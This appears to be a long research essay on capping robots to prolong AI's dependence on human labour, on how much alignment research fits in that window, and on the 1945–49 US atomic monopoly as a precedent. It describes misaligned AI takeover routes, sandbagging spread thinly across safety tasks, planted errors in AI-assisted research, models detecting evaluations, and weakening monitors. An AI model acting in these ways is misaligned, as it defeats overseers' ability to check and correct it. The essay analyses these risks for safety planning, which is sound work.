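A strict limit on robots would make people poorer than they could have been. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, as fast as world output, even with Plan A's cap. If robots could double only every three years, their number would grow about tenfold in a decade. If the economy grew only that much too, people would end up with about a twentieth of the wealth they would have under Plan A.

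Tenfold growth in ten years would still be extraordinary. If governments later lifted the cap, most people would get the rest of the wealth after a delay instead of losing it. But someone who is already old or ill might die during a ten-year delay.

Robots could matter most to such people. The Stanford review describes humanoids as promising for specialised healthcare roles, although cost, safety and poor training data are still obstacles. A cap in the next few years would therefore deprive them of little care, but a cap in the late 2030s might deprive them of a great deal.

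Governments could exempt care robots, but this would bring back the overhang. A robot that can help a frail person out of bed needs to move around safely and use its hands gently, and with new software it might also replace a failed server. Twenty million such robots in care homes would all be potential workers for AI. Machines that do one job, such as lifting patients, would be safer to exempt. Governments could also pay more people to be carers, which would be easier if AI had already put many office workers out of a job.

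These sacrifices would be for nothing if dangerous AI never came. Vitalik Buterin, in a comment that thezvi quotes, suggests that people who disagree about AI could agree in advance on events that would count as proof of serious trouble, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and accept a slowdown only if enough of them happened. Sceptics could sign because they expected none of them. thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have passed many supposed red lines without stopping. A trigger for limiting robots would also have to come before companies had built the millions of machines that a cap was supposed to prevent.

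### Effort that moves elsewhere

If robots became scarce, people and AI systems would look for substitutes. Companies could have AI direct more human workers. Investors might fund data centres instead of robots, so AI able to attempt a takeover could arrive sooner. A misaligned AI might work harder on self-replicating biological machines, one of the routes Cotra and Lee discussed that don't require robots.

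A limit on robots can delay self-sufficiency only until the next-fastest route succeeds. Suppose robots would make AI self-sufficient in eight years and new biology would do so in twelve. A limit that delayed the robots by ten years would delay self-sufficiency by only four. If the limit also led AI systems to work harder on biology and finish in ten years, the delay would be only two years.

A cap could still be useful, though this argument limits what it can achieve. Biology may prove much slower than robots, as Lee expects, and governments could restrict laboratories as well. Effort diverted from robots into AI-directed labour would also be less harmful, because AI would still need living people, even if it needed few of them to agree with it.

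### Limiting hardware first or software first

Plan A restrains software and lets hardware grow. Davidson instead proposes that governments first stop the construction of new data centres and fabs, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, countries could start building again, but construction would take time, and nobody would have a vast stock of chips ready to use.

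Davidson sees two main drawbacks to having fewer chips and better software. Developers might have to rely on smaller models that reason in internal codes nobody can read, whereas with plenty of chips they can run large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. Better software also leaks more easily than chips, so a secret project could use it. He thinks better security would help, as would methods that work only on very large numbers of chips or on special hardware.

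Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and gives this as a reason to start by limiting hardware, which is easier to add later than to remove. If unreadable models turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips and go back to readable ones. But if they started with Plan A and found that they could not detect cheating or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to persuade people to demolish very valuable data centres and fabs.

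Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, but he said "you can't really uninvent algorithms". A government could still destroy a data centre after it was built. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger versions of familiar ones. And if a safe method needed ten times as much computing power, a world with plenty of chips could run it.

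Both men are right about what is hard to undo. Software physically cannot be taken back. Hardware can be destroyed, but giving it up would be very hard politically. They disagree partly about whether governments would ever destroy it.

Simulations run by the AI Futures Project suggest that limiting hardware is not enough by itself. The group has played about ten games that began with an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. Kokotajlo recalled that in roughly two of them, the players cut the computing power available for AI without requiring companies to reveal their research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment hardly advanced. After a few years a new administration dropped the limits, and misaligned AI took over. So few games, played by people who already think about these dangers, cannot show how often this would happen, but they show how a limit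 can postpone a disaster without making it less likely.

The case for limiting hardware first is stronger for robots than for chips. Kokotajlo's best reasons for building more chips are that they make AI easier to read and give developers enough compute to use safer methods. More robots do neither, and although they produce wealth and may help build data centres, alignment research can go on without them. A government that accepted Plan A's build-up of chips could therefore still keep robots scarce, and allow more once it trusted the AI that would control them.

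## Whether a few years are enough to solve alignment

Delaying AI's self-sufficiency helps only if people can use the extra time to make AI safe. Whether a few years would be enough depends on when alignment researchers have to finish and how much of their work AI can do without undermining it.

### Two possible deadlines

Researchers may have to solve alignment before companies train the first AI able to take over, or they may have until AI becomes self-sufficient. The first deadline would leave them about half a year if it falls in mid-2027, and the second would leave them about nine years if it falls in 2036, Cotra's median for self-sufficiency.

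AI's physical dependence does not postpone the early deadline, because a company can train an AI in an existing data centre however few robots there are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default, so they have little reason to care how long it will depend on human workers. Scher and colleagues also work to the early deadline, since their treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so.

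The late deadline makes sense if people could keep testing, retraining and switching off a dangerous AI while it still needed them. Researchers could then study the system that worried them. In *AI 2027*, researchers lose that chance two and a half years before AI can survive without people. The deadline is therefore when people can no longer correct the AI, which could fall anywhere between the two dates.

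Developers may even have to solve alignment a little before the early deadline. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing an AI. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company could sabotage the training of its successor.

### Research needed and time available

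A simple model shows how much AI help researchers would need. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true values. Let R be the research still needed, in years of work at today's pace. Let W be the length of the window in years, and s the number of times faster that safety research goes with help from AI. Researchers finish in time if:

s × W ≥ R

Cotra's median would imply a window of 8.5 years. If R is 30 years, AI would then have to make safety research about 3.5 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up needed for other values. Its first row uses the early deadline, so the time available in that row is the time before the window opens.

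| Time available | If R is 5 years | If R is 30 years | If R is 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year (early deadline) | 10 times | 60 times | 200 times |
| 3 years (a short window) | 1.7 times | 10 times | 33 times |
| 8.5 years (Cotra's median) | No help needed | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| 48.5 years (Lee's median) | No help needed | No help needed | 2.1 times |

AI that helps with safety research will probably help with robotics and chip design too, which would bring self-sufficiency closer. If it shortens the window by a factor c, the condition becomes:

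(s ÷ c) × W ≥ R

If AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, its help doesn't increase the amount of research done before the window closes. An 8.5-year window yields 8.5 years' worth of research whether s and c are both 2 or both 20.

There is some reason to expect c to stay lower than s. Safety research is mostly thinking, writing code and running experiments on computers. Self-sufficiency also requires mines, power stations and chip factories, which take people years to build however quickly AI designs them. Suppose AI thinks 20 times as fast as people, but 60% of the time to self-sufficiency goes on construction that AI cannot speed up. Then c is about 1.6, and the 8.5-year window shrinks to 5.3 years. If only 10% of the time spent on safety research is unavoidable waiting, s is about 6.9. Researchers would then get 36 years of work done before the window closed, which is enough if R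 is 30.

That result depends on trusting the AI. If people had to check so much of its work that 40% of the research still went at human speed, s would fall to 2.3 and the total to about 12 years' worth. Skipping the checks would bring the calculated s back up to nearly 7, but a misaligned AI might then plant errors or leave out whatever would expose it, and this work would still be counted as progress in the formula. People who believed such research might hand over control sooner than they would have without it.

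A limit on robots would not make the AI any more trustworthy, but it would lengthen the window, which could help researchers who had to check all of the AI's work. Working 2.3 times as fast, they would need about 13 years to do 30 years' worth of work, so extending the window from 5.3 years to 13 would let them finish.

The weakest part of the model is R, which treats alignment as a known amount of work. Solving alignment may instead depend on an idea that someone has next year or never. R could also shrink once researchers have more capable systems to study, or grow if those systems turn out to be misaligned in new ways.

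### When to pause

A developer that can pause only once has to choose when. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises some rough notes on what a responsible company should do if it is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. According to the notes, the company should by default keep improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research, then stop and use most of its lead for safety work. A later pause produces more safety research because more capable AI does more work per month. A six-month pause produces a year and a half's worth of research if AI triples the pace, and ten years' worth if AI multiplies it by twenty.

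If the company waits, it has to work with more dangerous AI before it has made that AI safe. The roadmap accepts some of this risk but advises against going much further, since people would have to hold a smarter AI back until they understood its results, and the extra intelligence would then add little to s. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" when so little time is available, even with a sensible company in the lead.

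### The companies' plan to use AI

Wiblin says the companies plan to have AI do safety work, starting in earnest when AI begins to automate AI research, a period he and Cotra call crunch time. Alignment would have to share the AI labour redirected to safety with defences against biological weapons and hacking, and with efforts to help political institutions adapt.

Cotra hopes that early AI systems can help people control and align the next generation, which would then help with the one after that. She says many people who worry about AI dismiss this plan as crazy, but she thinks the principle is sound. She points out that police use cars to chase criminals who also use cars, and that defenders use computers to find weak points before hackers do.

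Cotra's comparison with police cars leaves out the main difficulty, because a police car has no goals of its own. Any misalignment that people missed in one generation of AI could also pass to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60%. The police also had decades to get used to cars, while she thinks people may have one, two or six years before change becomes too fast to manage.

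The companies might also not follow through, because their promises, as of October 2025, named no specific share of AI labour. If a company's AI systems did the work of 20,000 researchers, it could claim to have kept its promise whether it committed 1% of that labour, equivalent to 200 researchers, or 30%, equivalent to 6,000. It would face the most pressure to choose the lower figure when the higher one was most needed, since a rival could use the same months to pull ahead.

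Cotra wants companies to publish figures that would help the public see when crunch time is close. Every three months, they could report their best internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. She would treat a company's finding that it was making discoveries faster than before as the clearest signal, though a very late one. None of these figures would measure how much AI labour goes to safety, so companies would have to report that separately.

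### How much AI helps now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best recent figures on AI doing research. When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day and that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

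Judging by these figures, s still seems fairly low. If such tasks took up all of a researcher's time, and agents finished 46% of them instantly without needing checks, the researcher would work about 1.9 times as fast. Agents may also save some effort on tasks they fail to finish, but checking their work takes some. The success rate doubled in seven months, though, so s may not stay low.

OpenAI's tasks are also a better guide to how fast AI can improve AI than to how fast it can make AI safe. It is fairly easy to check whether code runs or a training run has crashed, but much harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest. An agent cannot practise this kind of safety research by trial and error if nobody can mark its answers.

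Outsiders have trouble measuring even the easier kind of progress. Anthropic gave METR a lot of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that it wouldn't help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

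A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), bears on how close the early deadline is. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How well alignment works now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. It adds that this could be wrong if the models hide some of their abilities, recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or change suddenly as they get larger.

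In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's reasoning without running new tests on its models.

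If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, companies are working to remove the main protection that exists in 2026. Each more capable model weakens it, and alignment would have to improve just as fast to compensate.

Anthropic also considers the danger that a model doing safety research could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can, and spread the bad work thinly over many tasks so that no single result looks suspicious. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe from this if it already knew the model was misaligned, or if the misalignment appeared only in certain situations. It is less confident about misalignment that is both hidden and present in all situations.

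The usual way to catch such behaviour is to have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so good results are less reassuring.

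UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists AI safety research, power grids and finance among the high-stakes settings where companies may use agents. If agents became harder to monitor, people would have to check more of the agents' research by hand or trust more of it unchecked. In the illustration above, raising the share of work done at human speed from 10% to 40% cut the speed-up by two-thirds.

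### Plan A's ten years

Some people building AI also think they need more time. When OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Plan A would provide about ten years. Those years come from a treaty that holds AI below superintelligence, so they do not depend on AI needing human labour. *Plan A by AI 2040*, the generally sympathetic review that doubted the robot cap, goes through the plan's timetable for alignment:

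| Year | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2033 | Companies come under pressure to train AI that seeks the truth |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts, and countries almost stop making it more capable |
| 2037 | Lie detectors work reliably on AI |
| 2038 | Engineers can write goals directly into an AI's code and weights |
| 2040 | People hand control to AI systems they are fairly sure they can trust |

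At first, people rely on controlling AI. Independently trained systems watch one another, and teams constantly try to defeat the safeguards. Researchers then learn to look inside models and redesign their training until they have expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Huge numbers of these systems then work on designs that people can properly understand or even prove safe. If this fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

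Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks three months would be nowhere near enough. Developers can usually fix a failure they can see, but a misaligned AI might hide its failures. Companies will also change how they build and train AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to start their safety work again more than once. Safety also takes extra resources. Seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car, and a safer AI may need a longer training run.

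He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers working alone to solve alignment. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Most of Plan A's promise therefore comes from a large speed-up, s, late in the decade. Suppose AI doubled the pace of safety research for the first five years and multiplied it by seven for the next five. The ten years would then yield 45 years' worth of research. If people never trusted the AI enough to use it this way, and the speed-up stayed at two, they would get only 20.

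Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and overall he expects that people will not solve alignment in time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of AI takeover for a similar set of cases. His estimates are 7% in the most favourable case, which he also calls Plan A, and 75% if hardly anyone makes a serious effort. These figures are personal judgements, but both men think that time and effort would make a large difference.

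The review of Plan A questions whether the lie detectors that much of the timetable depends on will work, and gives them about a 70% chance of being reliable in time. A lie detector would also miss an AI that wrongly believed it was aligned with people. One of the safeguards in 2035 is to make deals with misaligned AI, but nobody could check whether the AI intended to keep them until two years later.

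### A longer pause

Under Plan S, the main alternative that the AI Futures Project describes, governments would stop nearly all work on more capable AI for as long as they thought necessary. Major countries would ban the research, and computer scientists would come to regard it the way biologists regard human cloning, so progress would be at least ten times slower than before.

People who prefer Plan S would give up most of the speed-up from AI to get many more years. If s is close to 1, then 30 years' worth of research takes about 30 years, and the ban has to last that long. One contributor to Plan A would like a version of Plan S that lasted more than 25 years. In an online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". It chose Plan A largely because it expects any treaty to collapse eventually and wants alignment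 research to be as advanced as possible when that happens.

Secret projects are a greater worry under Plan S, since they have longer to catch up. The review of Plan A also says that a taboo would probably not be enough, and that a tenfold slowdown would require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. The ban could be hard to time, because AI might become good enough to enforce it only shortly before becoming too dangerous to stop. Economic growth would also be slower, so voters might lose patience.

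The two plans also start from different views about whether superintelligence can be avoided. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A's designers as believing that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Someone who thinks the world could do without it for a century has less reason to use expert-level AI to speed up research.

### If alignment is much easier or harder

A reader who thinks alignment is easy will think ten years is more time than it needs. The review of Plan A leans towards the view that alignment is modestly easier than the plan assumes. In the model, if R were only five years, Cotra's window would be long enough without any help from AI, and even a three-year window would require less than a twofold speed-up. People might then solve alignment during the period of physical dependence without a treaty, provided they kept control of AI while they worked.

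In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks the alignment problems are hard but solvable with its approach. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. In that case, more years of the same research would not help much, because researchers would need a different approach.

Some people in the discussion of Plan A are even more pessimistic. One gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of human control if leading companies continued roughly as they have so far, and wanted to restrict even the sharing of new methods between researchers. Another suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, R could be centuries, and even the half-century window implied by Lee's forecast might be too short.

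The second reader proposed making people more intelligent first, so that wiser researchers could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo replied that an improvement large enough to transform the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely within 60. He added that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster.

The alignment roadmap describes a quicker route, copying human brains into computers so that people could think as fast as AI. Its very low-confidence estimate is that this could take three to five years with fairly powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars, which might fit inside the window. But before solving alignment, people would need to trust AI with much of the research, or at least keep it under control.

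## How the United States used its atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is a partial test of whether people use a temporary advantage while they have it. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, but not when. In the meantime, American officials tried to put atomic energy under international control, hoped the bomb would give them leverage in diplomacy, discussed attacking the Soviet Union first, and built more bombs.

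### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this forecast, one of the earliest and best, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), their study of the period's lessons for AI. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was far more confident in the American lead. He wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to repeat the American achievement, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile.

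The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) became less accurate as it studied the question. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Earliest Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

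In July 1948 the CIA thought the American atomic monopoly would probably last another five years, until mid-1953, but it lasted only fourteen more months. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before President Truman announced it.

The main mistake was to rely on a single bottleneck, uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich uranium ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Analysts concluded that the Soviets could not make enough uranium metal, but Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals.

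The CIA had evidence of this. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to extract uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. Analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. In the summer of 1948 they accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought. But *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that they raised only the number of bombs they expected by 1955 and did not change the date they expected the first one.

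They also used the American project as a timetable, although Soviet scientists, unlike the Americans, knew that a bomb would work and had help from spies and captured German experts. The American government had also published an official account of its project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely discuss.

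Overconfidence weakened support for an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead, and many were certain they could win an arms race. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many officials opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. But the same confidence made an attack on the Soviet Union seem less urgent, so better forecasts might have encouraged war as well as diplomacy.

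### A plan for international ownership

In 1944, before the United States had an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to use the coming advantage by telling the Soviet Union about the project and starting negotiations. Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Secrecy then kept most officials from considering the problem until after Hiroshima.

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority, chaired the group, but the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the only member who understood atomic energy well. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

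The consultants thought that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. This was possible because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, nobody could make atomic explosives on a large scale without uranium. Countries would still do research and run power stations under licence. If anyone other than the Authority ran a dangerous plant, that alone would be a sign of trouble. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

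The plan relied partly on a technical fix that turned out to be unsound. Oppenheimer hoped the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that made it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted a country with enough skill and equipment could undo this, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical.

Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to stop the five great powers from using their UN Security Council veto to protect themselves from punishment. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not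 want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

Baruch explained his opposition to the veto in a speech on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave no time for a long debate. Critics such as Acheson replied that the veto hardly mattered, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which no veto could prevent.

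The order of events mattered more. Governments would have had to negotiate the details, but together the report and the speech imply roughly this sequence:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would explain enough of the science for other governments to judge the plan.
2. Once they had ratified a treaty, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and take control of it. Every country would have to let its staff in.
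3. The Authority would take over the plants that made bomb material, including the American ones, and build others abroad. The United States would share its industrial know-how.
4. When inspections and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. It would reveal how to build one only at this last stage.

The consultants wanted to protect the United States in case the plan failed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that the country would still be ahead if it did, because the American plants would stay where they were throughout the transition.

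### Why the Soviet Union refused

Under this sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its main protection first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet government had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required it to disclose its research and uranium while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If the Americans then withdrew from the plan, they would know which mines and laboratories to attack.

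Soviet leaders also feared that foreign inspectors would weaken their hold on a closed society. Most members of the United Nations were friendly to the United States, and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn predicted that any international authority would really be an American one.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament before inspection. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States found this unacceptable because it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

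The Soviet position later moved a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where Stalin would still have had a veto. Stalin agreed. Skobeltsyn had warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, so the offer may have been mainly for show.

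In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. Talks continued, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost any hope of success and was negotiating for propaganda. Serious negotiation had therefore ended about a year into the four-year monopoly.

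### Whether a deal was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. More competent diplomacy would probably not have solved either problem.

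Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control, while the historian Shane Maddock considers the view that Baruch designed it as propaganda. They also disagree about whether other leaders would have done better. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have acted differently from Truman, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was at first more open to cooperation than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

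The evidence about Stalin suggests that he was unlikely to accept any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. There is less evidence about whether he would have accepted a smaller agreement, such as a limit on the number of bombs. Neither government seriously offered one during the monopoly, so we cannot assume it would have failed.

### Pressure and preventive war

Some officials hoped that merely having the bomb would win concessions. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line with the Soviet Union in 1945 but found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. By December he had adopted Vannevar Bush's plan for cooperation in stages. Stalin was determined to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

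Others wanted to use the bomb while only the United States had it. In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, described the time before any rival could attack with such weapons as "our years of opportunity". Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic facilities.

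The most surprising supporter was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist in the First World War and later led campaigns against nuclear weapons. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war unconditionally from threatening it if the Soviet Union refused international control, and also asks whether Russell expected the threat to work. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly supported the threat and thought the Soviet government would probably give in. He still supported it in a private letter of May 1948, but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war".

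That November he told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted an immediate attack, which he denied. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Yet when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He said he had denied it earlier because he had forgotten his former views.

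Perkins thinks the denials were accurate if they referred to an unconditional attack, but doubts that Russell had forgotten his policy of threats, because Russell had described it in print in 1951. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the 1948 letter. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times that Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, and reports that Russell later called this "the worst thing" he ever said.

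Russell's argument can be put as a comparison of expected deaths. Let p be the chance that the Soviet Union gives in to the threat, and q the chance of a later nuclear war if nobody makes it. The threat costs fewer lives if:

(1 − p) × deaths in a war now < q × deaths in a later war

Suppose that a war in 1948 would kill 10 million people and a later one 100 million, and that p is 50%. The threat would lead to fewer expected deaths than making no threat if the chance of a later war were above 5%. But this assumes that a war in 1948 would remove the danger for good. If the United States could not find or destroy the Soviet programme, the later war might still happen, and its deaths would add to the 10 million. Russell also left out peaceful coexistence, which he came to support after both sides had the bomb.

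The assumption of a quick victory was badly wrong, because the United States had too few bombs and did not know where to drop them. Planners thought the Soviet army would probably occupy Europe for at least a year. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

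### The stockpile

The monopoly was weaker than it looked for much of its life, as Zaidi and Dafoe's figures for the number of American bombs show:

| Date | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| January 1946 | About 7 |
| End of 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | More than 100 |

Secrecy hid these numbers even from people who needed them. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 bombs, about 28 times as many as existed. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. American diplomats were therefore trying to bargain with the bomb when neither they nor their president knew how many the country had. The stockpile became substantial only when the monopoly was nearly over.

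By August 1949 the United States had more and better bombs, and a civilian commission to manage them. It had not used atomic weapons again or fought the Soviet Union. But it had no agreement on international control, and its arsenal had not stopped the Soviet programme. An arms race followed, as Bohr had feared. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, there were more than 10,000 warheads by 1959, and Britain, France and China had built their own atomic bombs by 1964. Some limits came later, when there were several nuclear powers instead of one.

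### Where the comparison with AI holds

As with the Soviet bomb, nobody knows when AI will become self-sufficient, and experts disagree by decades. The CIA's mistake is a warning to anyone who expects a shortage of precision gears or robot data to keep AI dependent on people. Such a shortage may be real, but if large numbers of robots start repairing one another, that should count for more than a theory about why they cannot. The Bitterfeld reports were valuable because they measured what the Soviet Union was actually producing.

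Countries and companies that lead in AI or robotics may be as reluctant as the United States was to give up an advantage before they can trust their rivals. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. The dispute over stages suggests a more practical lesson, that two governments may both want an agreement in principle and still fail to find a first step that leaves neither exposed. A robot cap would raise this problem if China had to open its factories before the United States slowed its AI companies.

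Verification creates a similar conflict. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn its owner's secrets or how to attack it. Atomic energy was easier to control in one respect, because it needed uranium. AI chips come from a few factories, which makes AI easier to control, but better software can make existing chips more dangerous.

### Where it fails

The Soviet Union had its own mines, scientists and army, so the United States could stop its atomic programme only by agreement or by force. AI is a technology rather than a rival state, and until it controls its own factories, it can become self-sufficient only if people build and deploy the machines it needs. People can therefore prolong AI's physical dependence by changing what they build, an option Truman lacked, but no single government makes that choice for everyone.

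Companies also mattered much less in the 1940s, because governments funded and controlled the early nuclear programmes and nobody was yet making large profits from atomic energy. Mines, chip factories and power companies can now profit from robots, so a limit on robots would have to overcome commercial pressure as well as national rivalry. Even in 1946, when there was hardly an industry to defend, Baruch changed the plan to give private companies a larger part.

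After losing its monopoly, the United States still had bombs, and each side could eventually deter the other because both could strike back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back, whereas there is no obvious level at which more AI capability stops being useful. If a misaligned AI became self-sufficient and took control, people might have no way to deter it.

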